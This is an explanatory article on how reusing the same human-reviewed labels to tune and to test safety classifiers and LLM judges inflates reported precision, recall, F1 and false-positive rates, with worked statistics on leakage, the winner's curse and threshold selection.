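# Using the same human-reviewed labels to tune and to test a safety classifier

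## Reviewed labels and the jobs they do in an evaluation

A safety classifier is a model that labels content or behaviour as safe or unsafe. Companies use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests to a chatbot, catch dangerous answers from it, or pick out actions in an AI agent's logs that a person should look at. Some are small models that do only this task. Others are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) given a written prompt, which are called LLM judges. Developers test both kinds by comparing their verdicts with reviewed labels, which are safe or unsafe labels that a person has given or confirmed. A reviewed label used as the correct answer in this comparison is called a gold label.

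Developers rarely have enough reviewed labels, so they tend to build the classifier with the same few hundred items they later test it on. The classifier then usually scores higher than it would on new material. The difference can be too small to matter or large, and it depends heavily on how developers used the labels before the test and how many they had.

### From a text to a verdict

Many classifiers produce a score and then convert it into a verdict. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service for developers, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, along with a yes-or-no flag. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated these scores to reflect likelihood, so a score of 0.8 should mean roughly an 80% chance that the content belongs in the category.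 OpenAI's guide to the endpoint advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic blocking decisions. A developer who wants to be stricter or laxer than the built-in flag chooses a threshold, the score at or above which an item counts as unsafe. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration, which would again require labelled items.

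An LLM judge can return a label without a score. The open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text according to whatever policy the developer writes into the prompt, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the organisation ROOST, explains how to write one. The prompt contains instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and non-violating content, and four to six short examples labelled 0 or 1. If the developer asks for a single character in reply, there is no threshold to adjust, and the wording of the policy determines how strict the judge is. Rewriting a criterion changes the labels of some items, much as moving a threshold would. Developers who want a score can use the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, or run the same prompt several times and count the "unsafe" answers.

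### Why reviewed unsafe items are scarce

Most of what people type into a chatbot is harmless, so reviewers read a lot of safe text for every unsafe item they find. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives unusually full figures. The team was building a safety classifier for Mandarin as written in Taiwan and started with about 25,000 conversations from a Taiwanese chatbot, which yielded 21,012 different prompts. Two existing classifiers scored these, and the team selected 930 for human review. At least two annotators labelled each item and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 48 unsafe prompts, about 5% of those reviewed and 0.2% of the full set. The true share in the full set could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 20,082 prompts.

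A Taiwanese web forum gave a better yield, with 621 of the 2,009 selected items labelled unsafe and 968 labelled safe. The annotators were unsure about the other 420 or found that they fell outside the labelling criteria. To get more unsafe items, the team had an LLM without the usual safety restrictions write three unsafe variants of each of 882 safe chatbot prompts. They reviewed the results and kept 633. In total, the reviewers went through about 5,600 items to obtain 1,302 unsafe labels.

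The finished pool of 18,134 prompts is 7.18% unsafe. Chu and colleagues compare this with the natural rate in conversations between users and AI systems, but it depends on how they assembled the pool, and nearly half the unsafe prompts are machine-written. At most 1,850 of the 16,832 safe prompts can have come out of the human review, and the rest were labeled safe because they scored low in the automated screening. A "human-annotated" safety data set may therefore contain many labels that no human reviewed.

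Reviewing also takes people who know the policy. The annotators for TWGuard had to separate prompts that a filter should block from sensitive prompts that the chatbot should answer with care, and reasonable people disagree about which are which. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) notes that people interpret the same policy differently and that some moderators take longer than others to absorb a change in it. It also describes the emotional exhaustion and psychological stress that come from continual exposure to harmful material. Research teams plan for this. GuardZoo, a collection of relabelled safety data in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), was annotated under access controls and with provisions for the annotators' wellbeing. Because of these demands, a team that runs short of labels often can't easily get many more.

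### Precision, recall and F1 on 400 conversations

Suppose a team has 400 reviewed conversations, of which 100 are unsafe. It runs its classifier on all of them with the threshold at 0.5. The classifier flags 80 of the unsafe conversations and 40 of the safe ones.

| | Reviewers: unsafe | Reviewers: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: unsafe | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Classifier: safe | 20 | 260 | 280 |
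| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, 80/120 = 0.667. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, 80/100 = 0.80. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 40 + 20} = 0.727$$

The false positive rate is the share of safe conversations that the classifier flags, 40/300 = 0.133. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 340/400 = 0.85. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that marked every conversation safe would score 0.75.

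Lowering the threshold can only add items to the flagged group, so recall and the false positive rate rise or stay the same, while precision and F1 can rise or fall. Choosing a threshold therefore involves a trade-off, and developers want labels so they can measure it.

The example has few unsafe conversations, so each one noticeably affects the scores. Catching one more would add a percentage point of recall and raise F1 from 0.727 to 0.733. With the 48 unsafe chatbot prompts that Chu and colleagues found, catching one more would add about two points of recall. The example also has a much higher share of unsafe conversations, a quarter, than ordinary traffic does. If 1% of 10,000 live conversations were unsafe, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would find 80 of the 100 unsafe conversations and wrongly flag 1,320 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision would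 fall from 0.667 to 0.057. Precision and F1 carry over to live use only if the unsafe share in the test is similar to that in live traffic, however careful evaluators are about reusing labels.

### The jobs a label can do

Scoring is only one use for a reviewed label. Developers also put labels to work earlier, in at least four ways.

- They train the model on them. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company describes traditional safety classifiers as the product of thousands of hand-picked examples, from which the model has to infer a policy that it never sees. OpenAI's internal policy-reading model also learned from labels, through rewards for matching the judgements of human experts.
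- They set a threshold with them. The developers of Qwen3Guard needed to know at which word a response turns unsafe. They sampled many continuations from each point in the response, had a classifier judge them, and required the unsafe share to reach a cut-off before they would mark that point unsafe. They settled on 85%, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), because pilot experiments at that value agreed well with human annotations.
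- They print them in a judge's prompt as worked examples. The labelled items from which they draw these examples are the few-shot pool.
- They edit the prompt in the light of them. In the procedure that OpenAI published in 2023, policy experts label a small "golden set", GPT-4 labels the same items without access to the answers, and the experts study the discrepancies, clarify the policy and repeat until they are satisfied.

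The last of these is easy to overlook because the model never has access to the labels. The experts read the labels and write what they learn into the policy text. OpenAI offers the procedure as a way to write a better policy, which is a good use of a golden set, and does not claim that the agreement reached at the end measures performance on new content.

Machine learning has separate names for the sets of labelled items that do these jobs. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the tuning set, which many authors call the validation or development set, to choose the threshold, the prompt or any other setting. They then score the finished classifier on the test set. Some authors swap "validation" and "test", so it is safer to check what a set of labels influenced than to rely on its name. A test set is a holdout only if its gold labels influenced no choice about the classifier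 before the scoring. Chu and colleagues put 16,267 of their 18,134 items into training and reserved the other 1,867 for evaluation. If the unsafe rate is the same in both sets, the test set contains about 134 unsafe items.

With 400 conversations and no training to do, splitting them into tuning and test sets can seem unnecessary. But one conversation can have several jobs in an evaluation. For example, a user says they are worried about a former partner and, over six turns, asks how to read the messages on her phone. Two reviewers disagree about the label, discuss it and settle on "unsafe". The team's LLM judge scores the conversation 0.46, so at a threshold of 0.5 it is one of the 20 misses.

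An engineer sees that several of those misses scored just below the threshold and lowers it to 0.45, so the conversation now counts as a hit. A colleague revising the prompt wants examples close to the decision boundary, as OpenAI's guide recommends, and adds the conversation with its label because two reviewers disagreed about it. The policy lead reads the errors from an earlier run and, with this conversation in mind, adds a line saying that reading another adult's messages without consent is unsafe whatever reason the user gives. Before launch, someone runs the judge on the whole spreadsheet again and reports precision, recall and F1.

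The conversation appears among the true positives. A correct verdict on it carries almost no information, since the prompt contains the answer and the team has fitted both the threshold and the policy around the case. The team ended up testing on tuning data without deciding to, because each person used the best labelled items available and there was only one file. The changes may well have improved the judge, and the new line in the policy will probably catch some new conversations. But the team can't tell from the final run how many, and the figures from that run will tend to be too high. The expected size of that excess is called the optimism of the estimate.

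### Leakage, and two problems that resemble it

The general name for this fault is leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target, the answer the model is supposed to predict, to which the modeller had no legitimate access. The paper's remedy is disciplined data management and a strict separation between learning and predicting. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship is absent from the population the researchers are making claims about, so it usually inflates the measured performance.

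The older definition fits the reuse of gold labels more directly. When an engineer moves a threshold after looking at the misses, no input feature changes, and information from the labels reaches the classifier through the engineer's decision. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of eight types of leakage also covers this case. The simplest type is having no test set at all. Another is selecting features by how well they perform on the test data, which is the same act as selecting a threshold that way. A third is duplication, where the same item appears on both sides of the split, as the phone conversation did once it was in the prompt. They also include removing borderline cases from a test set, as in a study of autism prediction, because the remaining cases are easier than the population. Safety data sets that drop every item on which the annotators were unsure may have the same problem.

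Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 publications. They call the count a lower bound, and because they did not sample systematically, it can't be used to estimate how common leakage is. When they re-analyzed civil war prediction studies and corrected the errors, the apparent advantage of complex models over decades-old logistic regression disappeared.

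They concede that errors matter less in engineering than in science, since a rough idea of performance is often enough to decide whether to deploy a product. A team choosing whether to give a classifier a trial run can accept a recall figure that is a few points too high. That error is harder to justify when someone cites the figure as evidence, for instance that a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, or that one classifier beats another by two points of F1.

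Contamination of the pretraining data also makes a classifier look better in testing than in use. It occurs when the underlying language model has learned from the text of a public benchmark, perhaps with its labels. This happens before the team starts working with the model, and the team often has no way to check for it. A private set of 400 conversations that never left the company is safe from contamination, but information from its labels can still leak into the classifier if the team uses them to choose a threshold.

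A classifier can also do worse after release because the kind of input changes. Chu and colleagues give the example of the word *xífù*, which commonly means daughter-in-law in Taiwan and often means wife elsewhere in the Mandarin-speaking world, so a classifier can test well in one place and misread people in another. Kapoor and Narayanan call the failure to carry over to a different population "related but distinct" from leakage, though their taxonomy counts a test set drawn from the wrong population as a type of leakage. A fresh sample helps to distinguish a change of input from the effect of reusing labels. If a team reviews new conversations from the same source as the old ones and the scores drop by more than chance would explain, a change of input is a poor explanation and the reuse of labels becomes a leading one.

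## Resubstitution estimates and generalisation estimates

The team's final run scored the judge on the same conversations they had used to tune it, which gives a resubstitution estimate. When the score counts mistakes, Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005) also call it "apparent error" in *Prediction error estimation*. The team would rather know the judge's generalisation performance, which is how well the finished judge does on new conversations from the same source.

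### Optimism in symbols

Let *D* be the *n* labelled items, and suppose the team chooses among *K* settings, which could be prompts, thresholds or anything else it can vary. Let $g_k$ be the score of setting *k* on *D*, and $G_k$ its expected score on new items from the same source. Nobody can observe $G_k$ directly. The score $g_k$ is an estimate of it, and would come out differently on another *n* items. If the team picks the setting with the highest score and we call that setting $\hat{k}$, then

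$$\text{resubstitution estimate} = g_{\hat{k}} = \max_k g_k, \qquad \text{generalisation performance} = G_{\hat{k}}$$

$$\text{optimism} = \omega = E\left[\,g_{\hat{k}} - G_{\hat{k}}\,\right]$$

The *E* stands for the average over all the sets of *n* items that the team might have drawn.

Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, defined optimism in almost this way, but he counted errors instead of correct verdicts, so his optimism is the true error rate minus the apparent one. He studied models fitted to very small data sets, where the gap can be very large. Optimism grew with the flexibility of the classifier and shrank as the data increased. In one simulation, a classifier with five input variables and 14 training cases got 7% of those cases wrong on average, and 25% of new cases. With two variables and 14 cases the figures were 26% and 36%, and with two variables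 and 20 cases they were 28% and 34%.

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, explained where the gap comes from. Let $y_i$ be the label of item *i* (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's verdict on it. If the texts stay the same and only the labels vary by chance, expected optimism is

$$\omega = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

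The covariance measures how strongly an item's own label influences the verdict on that item. The formula comes from writing an error as $y_i + \hat{y}_i - 2y_i\hat{y}_i$, which is 1 when label and verdict differ and 0 when they agree, and comparing its average on the old labels with its average on fresh ones. A label that had no influence on the classifier adds nothing to the sum. One of 400 labels used to set a threshold usually adds very little, because flipping it would rarely change the verdict on its own item. A label printed in the judge's prompt beside the item's text can add a lot.

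Efron's example was a professional American football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A model with two fitted parameters used distance to predict whether each kick would succeed, and it got 31 wrong. Efron estimated the optimism at 1.2 percentage points. When he refitted the model to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

### Why the best score is too high on average

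The general result needs only a few lines. Assume that each setting's score is right on average, so $E[g_k] = G_k$, and let *b* be the setting with the highest true performance. Whatever items the team happens to draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of *b*:

$$\max_k g_k \;\geq\; g_b$$

Taking averages of both sides gives

$$E\left[\max_k g_k\right] \;\geq\; E[g_b] = G_b = \max_k G_k \;\geq\; E\left[G_{\hat{k}}\right]$$

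The last step holds because the team can't pick a setting that is truly better than the best one. Optimism is the difference between the two ends of this chain, so it can't be negative. It is positive if some other setting has a chance of outscoring *b* on the items drawn.

The proof applies whether or not the team chose well. Suppose the team has two prompts with true accuracies of 0.82 and 0.78, and scores each on a separate set of 200 items. The better prompt wins about 84% of the time. The winner's true accuracy averages 0.814, compared with 0.80 from choosing at random, so the comparison was worth making. But the winner's score averages 0.823, about one percentage point too high.

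The proof assumes that the metric is right on average for a fixed setting. This holds for accuracy and recall, but F1 is a ratio and can be slightly off in small samples, so the proof covers it only approximately. The proof also assumes that the list of settings exists before anyone looks at the labels. If an engineer reads the errors and then writes an eleventh prompt to fix them, that prompt's score is biased even before it is compared with the others.

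Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) applies the idea to prompts: the highest observed score is likely to be partly due to chance in the sample, even if the LLM has learned nothing from the labels.

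Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, had made a similar argument about conventional classifiers. Developers knew that a model could fit the quirks of its training data, and Cawley and Talbot showed that the choice of a few settings could fit the quirks of the validation data too. They traced the problem to variance in the validation score. A score that is right on average can still be a poor guide if it varies so much that the best-looking setting changes from sample to sample.

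One experiment used 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 items each. A program adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its estimated error. The estimate kept falling, on average, throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

They found the same pattern in real data. They compared a classifier with one sensitivity setting for all its input variables to a version with a separate setting for each. The second version can reproduce the first version's behaviour, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. On the *heart* data set, with 170 training items and 13 variables, the second version scored better on the criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its error on test data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version.

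Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from a common shortcut, in which developers choose the settings once on all the data and then split it for testing. Compared with choosing the settings afresh inside each split, the shortcut gave a lower error rate on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On 11 of them, the gap was more than twice its standard error. The classifier had only two settings to tune. The median gap was 0.2 points, too small to affect most deployment decisions, but Cawley and Talbot point out that in many cases the gap was about as large as the usual difference between competing algorithms.

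### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose a team writes ten prompts for its judge and, unknown to the team, every one has a true accuracy of 0.80. It scores each prompt on 200 items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} = 0.028$$

If the ten scores have independent errors and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest will be 1.54 standard errors above the true value on average. The 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, $10\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx$, where $\varphi$ is the density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability. The highest-scoring prompt will show an accuracy of about 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.028 = 0.84. It will get about 169 items right, compared with its long-run average of 160, and the team will probably believe that its prompt engineering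 worked.

The same calculation gives the expected excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of prompts and items:

| Items per prompt | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Quadrupling the number of labelled items halves the amount by which the resubstitution estimate exceeds the generalisation estimate. Comparing 50 prompts instead of 10 increases this excess by less than half, so most of it comes from the first few comparisons.

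These figures are too high for most real comparisons, because a team normally scores all its prompts on the same 200 items. If the sample happens to contain many easy conversations, all ten prompts score higher and none gains an advantage. Only luck that differs between prompts can affect which one scores highest.

To put a number on this, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two prompts' scores. The expected excess then becomes

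$$1.54 \times 0.028 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Each prompt gets about 40 of the 200 items wrong. If two prompts made their mistakes independently, they would share about 8 mistakes. If they share 24, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the expected excess falls from 4.4 points to 3.1. If they share 34, as might happen with ten light rewordings of one policy, $\rho$ is about 0.81 and the expected excess is 1.9 points. When prompts differ a lot in approach, chance has more effect on which one scores highest, but the prompts are also more likely to differ in quality, which is a good reason to compare them.

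Two 2026 papers study this bias in LLM evaluation. *SOTA or Luck?* describes it in public leaderboards, where the top model's score is likely to be an overestimate, and proposes a correction that allows for correlation among models tested on the same task. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tests the theory on loops in which an LLM proposes several rewrites of a prompt, the program keeps the one that scores best on a small selection set, and the cycle repeats. The selection sets held 8 to 256 items, and a separate gold set of 600 items showed how much each rewrite had really helped. Across nine experimental settings, the winning rewrite's measured gain exceeded its real gain by about as much as expected from the noise in the scores.

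### Chance, change and confidence intervals

Resubstitution estimates of error are optimistic on average, but any one of them can be too low or too high. In his 1986 paper, Efron ran 100 simulated trials with 20 items each. The apparent error rate averaged 25.4% and the true rate averaged 34.2%, but the true rate was higher in only 80% of the trials. In the rest, the apparent rate was accurate or too pessimistic.

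A proper holdout also has sampling error. A prompt with a true accuracy of 0.80, tested on 200 fresh items, will score between about 0.745 and 0.855 in 95% of samples. These errors are as often upward as downward, so they average out over repeated tests. Optimism consistently inflates the score, so it does not average out. It can still be hard to see in a single retest, because the expected drop of 4.4 points in the ten-prompt example is only about one and a half times the standard error of the new score. If a team retests its winning prompt once and the score holds up, both scores may have been high by chance.

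A change in the data, unlike optimism, alters the true performance. If the winning prompt scores 0.84 in testing and 0.74 after the product launches in another country, four points of the ten-point drop could be due to optimism in the test score and the other six to harder conversations.

Confidence intervals don't correct for this optimism. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score, which in the ten-prompt example gives roughly 0.79 to 0.90 around the average winning score. It allows for sampling error in the score of one prompt chosen in advance, but not for choosing the best of ten. The interval contains the true value of 0.80 only if none of the ten scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is $0.975^{10}$, or about 78%, and when the interval misses, it nearly always lies entirely above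 the true value. Adding items shrinks the optimism and the width of the interval in the same proportion, so the coverage stays at about 78%.

### Measurements on 2,047 data sets

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, the largest attempt to measure the effect, Roth (2026) compared deliberately faulty evaluations with sound ones on 2,047 public data sets. Each data set was a table of numbers and categories with a yes-or-no outcome to predict, and the median size was 1,901 rows. Roth measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

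In the experiment closest to prompt selection, Roth drew some configurations from a pool of 19, covering three common types of model with various settings, and kept the one that scored best on the test data. With ten configurations, the reported AUC was 0.040 higher on average than in the sound comparison, and higher on 92% of the data sets. The average difference was 0.022 with five configurations and 0.044 with all 19.

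Some of this difference is real improvement rather than optimism, because the sound comparison used one configuration picked at random, and the best of ten on test results will usually be a better model than a random pick. Roth tried to separate the two with a second experiment, which kept the model fixed and varied only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. If seeds make no lasting difference to quality, any gain from picking the best seed is luck. On that assumption, luck accounts for roughly 90% of the 0.040 at the median data-set size. Roth acknowledges that the paper doesn't test the assumption.

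The result with only one configuration counts against reading the 0.040 too precisely. With nothing to select, the two procedures should agree on average, but the "faulty" one came out 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but a gap that consistent over 2,047 data sets is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the procedures must have differed in some other way too. Similarly, in another experiment, choosing among whole algorithms raised AUC by 0.013 whether there were 1, 5 or 11 candidates. Roth attributes the lack of growth to correlated errors among the algorithms, which is plausible but can't explain a gain when there is only one candidate.

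The seed results fit the theory much better. For random forests, which average many randomly built decision trees, the best of 5 seeds beat the average by 0.012, the best of 10 by 0.016 and the best of 100 by 0.026. The expected maximum of normal draws is 1.16 standard errors above the mean for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, and the gains rise in almost exactly the same proportion. Logistic regression gives the same model whatever the seed, so its gain was zero.

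To see how sample size matters, Roth cut the larger data sets down to various sizes and repeated the comparisons:

| Rows | Best of 10 configurations | Best of 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Both gains are much larger at 50 rows than at 10,000. The gain from choosing a configuration levels off, and Roth attributes about 90% of what remains at 10,000 rows to real differences between models. That would help to explain why the gain hardly varied with size across the full collection of data sets (a correlation of −0.04). If the seed gain were pure noise, it should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000, but it fell to 0.007. The results for 5,000 rows and above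 come from 152 data sets and the others from 239, so the change of data sets may explain part of the sudden drop.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to safety classifiers. The study is a preprint by a single author, who also develops software meant to prevent these errors and has not yet released the raw results. It includes no text data or LLMs. It also uses AUC, which depends on how a model ranks items and not on the threshold, so it can't show how much threshold tuning inflates precision, recall or F1. The most useful finding for a team with 200 or 400 labels is that selection gains were large at those sizes, and the theory gives good reason to expect the same elsewhere.

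### What inflated figures do to later estimates

Teams often use a judge's measured performance to estimate other quantities, such as the share of their traffic that is unsafe. The raw share that the judge flags is a poor estimate of this, because the judge misses some unsafe conversations and flags some safe ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity (also called recall) and its specificity (the share of safe items it does not flag).

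If $\theta$ is the true unsafe share, the expected flag rate *p* is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 10% of conversations and has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.95. The corrected unsafe share is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. If the team instead measured the judge on the labels it had tuned on, and got 0.88 and 0.97, the corrected share would be 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. In a million conversations, the team would report about 82,000 unsafe ones when the true number was about 67,000.

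The two errors shift the estimate in opposite directions. Overstating sensitivity alone would lower it to 6.0%, because the team would think it was missing fewer unsafe conversations than it was. Overstating specificity alone would raise it to 9.1%, because the team would count some false alarms as unsafe conversations. When most traffic is safe, small errors in specificity matter most. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of conversations even if all of them are harmless, and the team, using the inflated figures, would then estimate that 2.4% of traffic is unsafe.

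Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected share that includes sampling error in the labelled set. With 100 unsafe and 300 safe labelled conversations and a very large amount of traffic, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points at the true sensitivity and specificity. This is as large as the error that the inflated figures caused, so 400 labels give a rough estimate either way. But using the inflated figures in the formula lowers the standard error to 1.1 points, so the less accurate estimate has a narrower interval.

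## How choosing a threshold on gold labels raises the scores

A developer who tries every threshold on the gold labels and keeps the best one is doing what the team with ten prompts did, and the winning score is too high for the same reason. This happens even though the threshold is a single number and moving it doesn't change the classifier's score for any item.

### Where the best cut-off settles

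To find the best threshold, a developer sorts the labelled items from highest to lowest score, then flags them one at a time and recalculates the metric after each. With 100 items and no tied scores, this gives 101 possible results, from flagging nothing to flagging everything.

Suppose the set has ten unsafe conversations and 90 safe ones, and the threshold starts at 0.50. The middle of the list looks like this:

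| Lowest flagged score | Gold label of that item | Unsafe items flagged | Safe items flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | unsafe | 7 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.70 | 0.737 |
| 0.51 | safe | 7 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| 0.48 | unsafe | 8 | 3 | 0.727 | 0.80 | 0.762 |
| 0.46 | safe | 8 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| 0.44 | safe | 8 | 5 | 0.615 | 0.80 | 0.696 |
| 0.41 | unsafe | 9 | 5 | 0.643 | 0.90 | 0.750 |

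Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.47 flags one more unsafe conversation and no additional safe ones. Recall rises by ten points and F1 by six, and precision does not fall.

The gain may not be as large on new data. Suppose that in the long run 3% of unsafe conversations and 0.4% of safe ones score between 0.47 and 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.47 would then raise recall by three points on average, compared with ten in the original sample. In a new set of the same size, it would flag an average of 0.3 more unsafe items and 0.36 more safe ones. If the classifier's long-run performance at 0.50 matches the sample, F1 would rise from 0.700 to about 0.707, roughly a ninth of the gain in the original sample. The chance that a new set would again have at least one unsafe item and no safe ones between 0.47 and 0.50 is about 18%.

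The cut-off with the highest F1 on the gold labels always has an unsafe item just above it and a safe item, or the end of the list, just below. This follows from the formula for F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Flagging one more unsafe item always raises F1, because it adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. Flagging one more safe item adds 1 to the bottom only, so it can never raise F1. On new data, items that score just above or below the cut-off could have either label.

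Neighbouring thresholds give almost every item the same verdict, so 101 thresholds leave much less room for luck than 101 different prompts. How much they leave is easiest to see with a worthless classifier that scores items at random. Its true recall equals its true false positive rate at every threshold, so the difference between the two, known as the Youden index, is zero. In a large enough sample with $n_u$ unsafe and $n_s$ safe items, the highest Youden index that a developer will find is, on average, close to

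$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_u}+\frac{1}{n_s}}$$

With ten unsafe and 90 safe items, random scores would seem to catch unsafe items at a rate about 21 percentage points above the false-alarm rate if the team chose the threshold on the same labels it tests on. With 100 unsafe and 300 safe items, the gap would be about 7 points. The number of items in the rarer class matters most. If the team kept its ten unsafe items and raised the number of safe ones from 90 to 9,000, the gap would only fall from about 21 points to 20.

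### A threshold with no false alarms

We can calculate exactly how much this inflates the scores for one way of setting a threshold. Suppose a team wants no false positives and sets the threshold just above the highest score among its *n* safe conversations. The false positive rate measured on those same conversations is 0.

Now a new safe conversation arrives from the same source. Together with the old ones that makes *n* + 1 safe conversations, and, if ties are impossible, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one causes a false alarm only if it is the highest, so the expected true false positive rate is

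$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 100 safe conversations in the test set, the expected false alarm rate on new safe conversations is about 1%. The team should therefore expect about 98 false alarms among 9,900 safe conversations in live traffic, even though the threshold caused none in testing.

The team could also be unluckier than that. The true rate exceeds some level $\alpha$ only if all *n* scores fall below the point that a share $\alpha$ of safe conversations exceed. Each score does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so

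$$P(\text{true false positive rate} > \alpha) = (1-\alpha)^n$$

With *n* = 100, this probability is 5% when $\alpha$ is 2.95%. So in one case in twenty, the true rate will be above 2.95%, which is nearly 300 false alarms in the same traffic.

The result is one case of a formula from Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They put the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the *n* safe scores and bound the probability that the true rate exceeds $\alpha$:

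$$P(\text{true false positive rate} > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}$$

Setting *k* = *n* reduces the formula to $(1-\alpha)^n$. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this formula to choose thresholds with a guaranteed limit on false positives. The guarantee requires a minimum number of safe items because, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if using the highest safe score as the threshold doesn't meet the limit, no lower threshold can.

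The same argument applies to recall, where it may matter more for safety. If a team lowers the threshold until the classifier catches all ten unsafe conversations in its set, apparent recall is 100%. But a new unsafe conversation has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all ten, so expected true recall is about 91%, and there is a 5% chance that true recall is below 74%. When a team reports that its monitor caught every known case, it matters whether anyone set the threshold after looking at those cases.

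### Maximum F1

Many teams choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the scores are calibrated, this threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator equals the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items, so flagging one more item always adds 1 to it. If that item has probability *s* of being unsafe, flagging it adds 2*s* to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises if 2*s* is greater than the current F1, that is, if *s* is greater than half the current F1. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.80 should flag everything that scores 0.40 or more.

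F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 0.5. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, contrast this with accuracy, for which the best threshold on calibrated scores is 0.5. A developer who lowers the threshold from a default of 0.5 to improve F1 is therefore usually right to do so, and part of the measured gain is real.

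The part of the gain that isn't due to luck can be large. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested classifiers on 100,000 items from an artificial data set with few positives. The best classifier without an adjusted threshold had an F1 of 58.0%. Adjusting the threshold raised F1 to 67.5%, the highest value any classifier could reach on that distribution. With so many items, luck can explain almost none of this gain.

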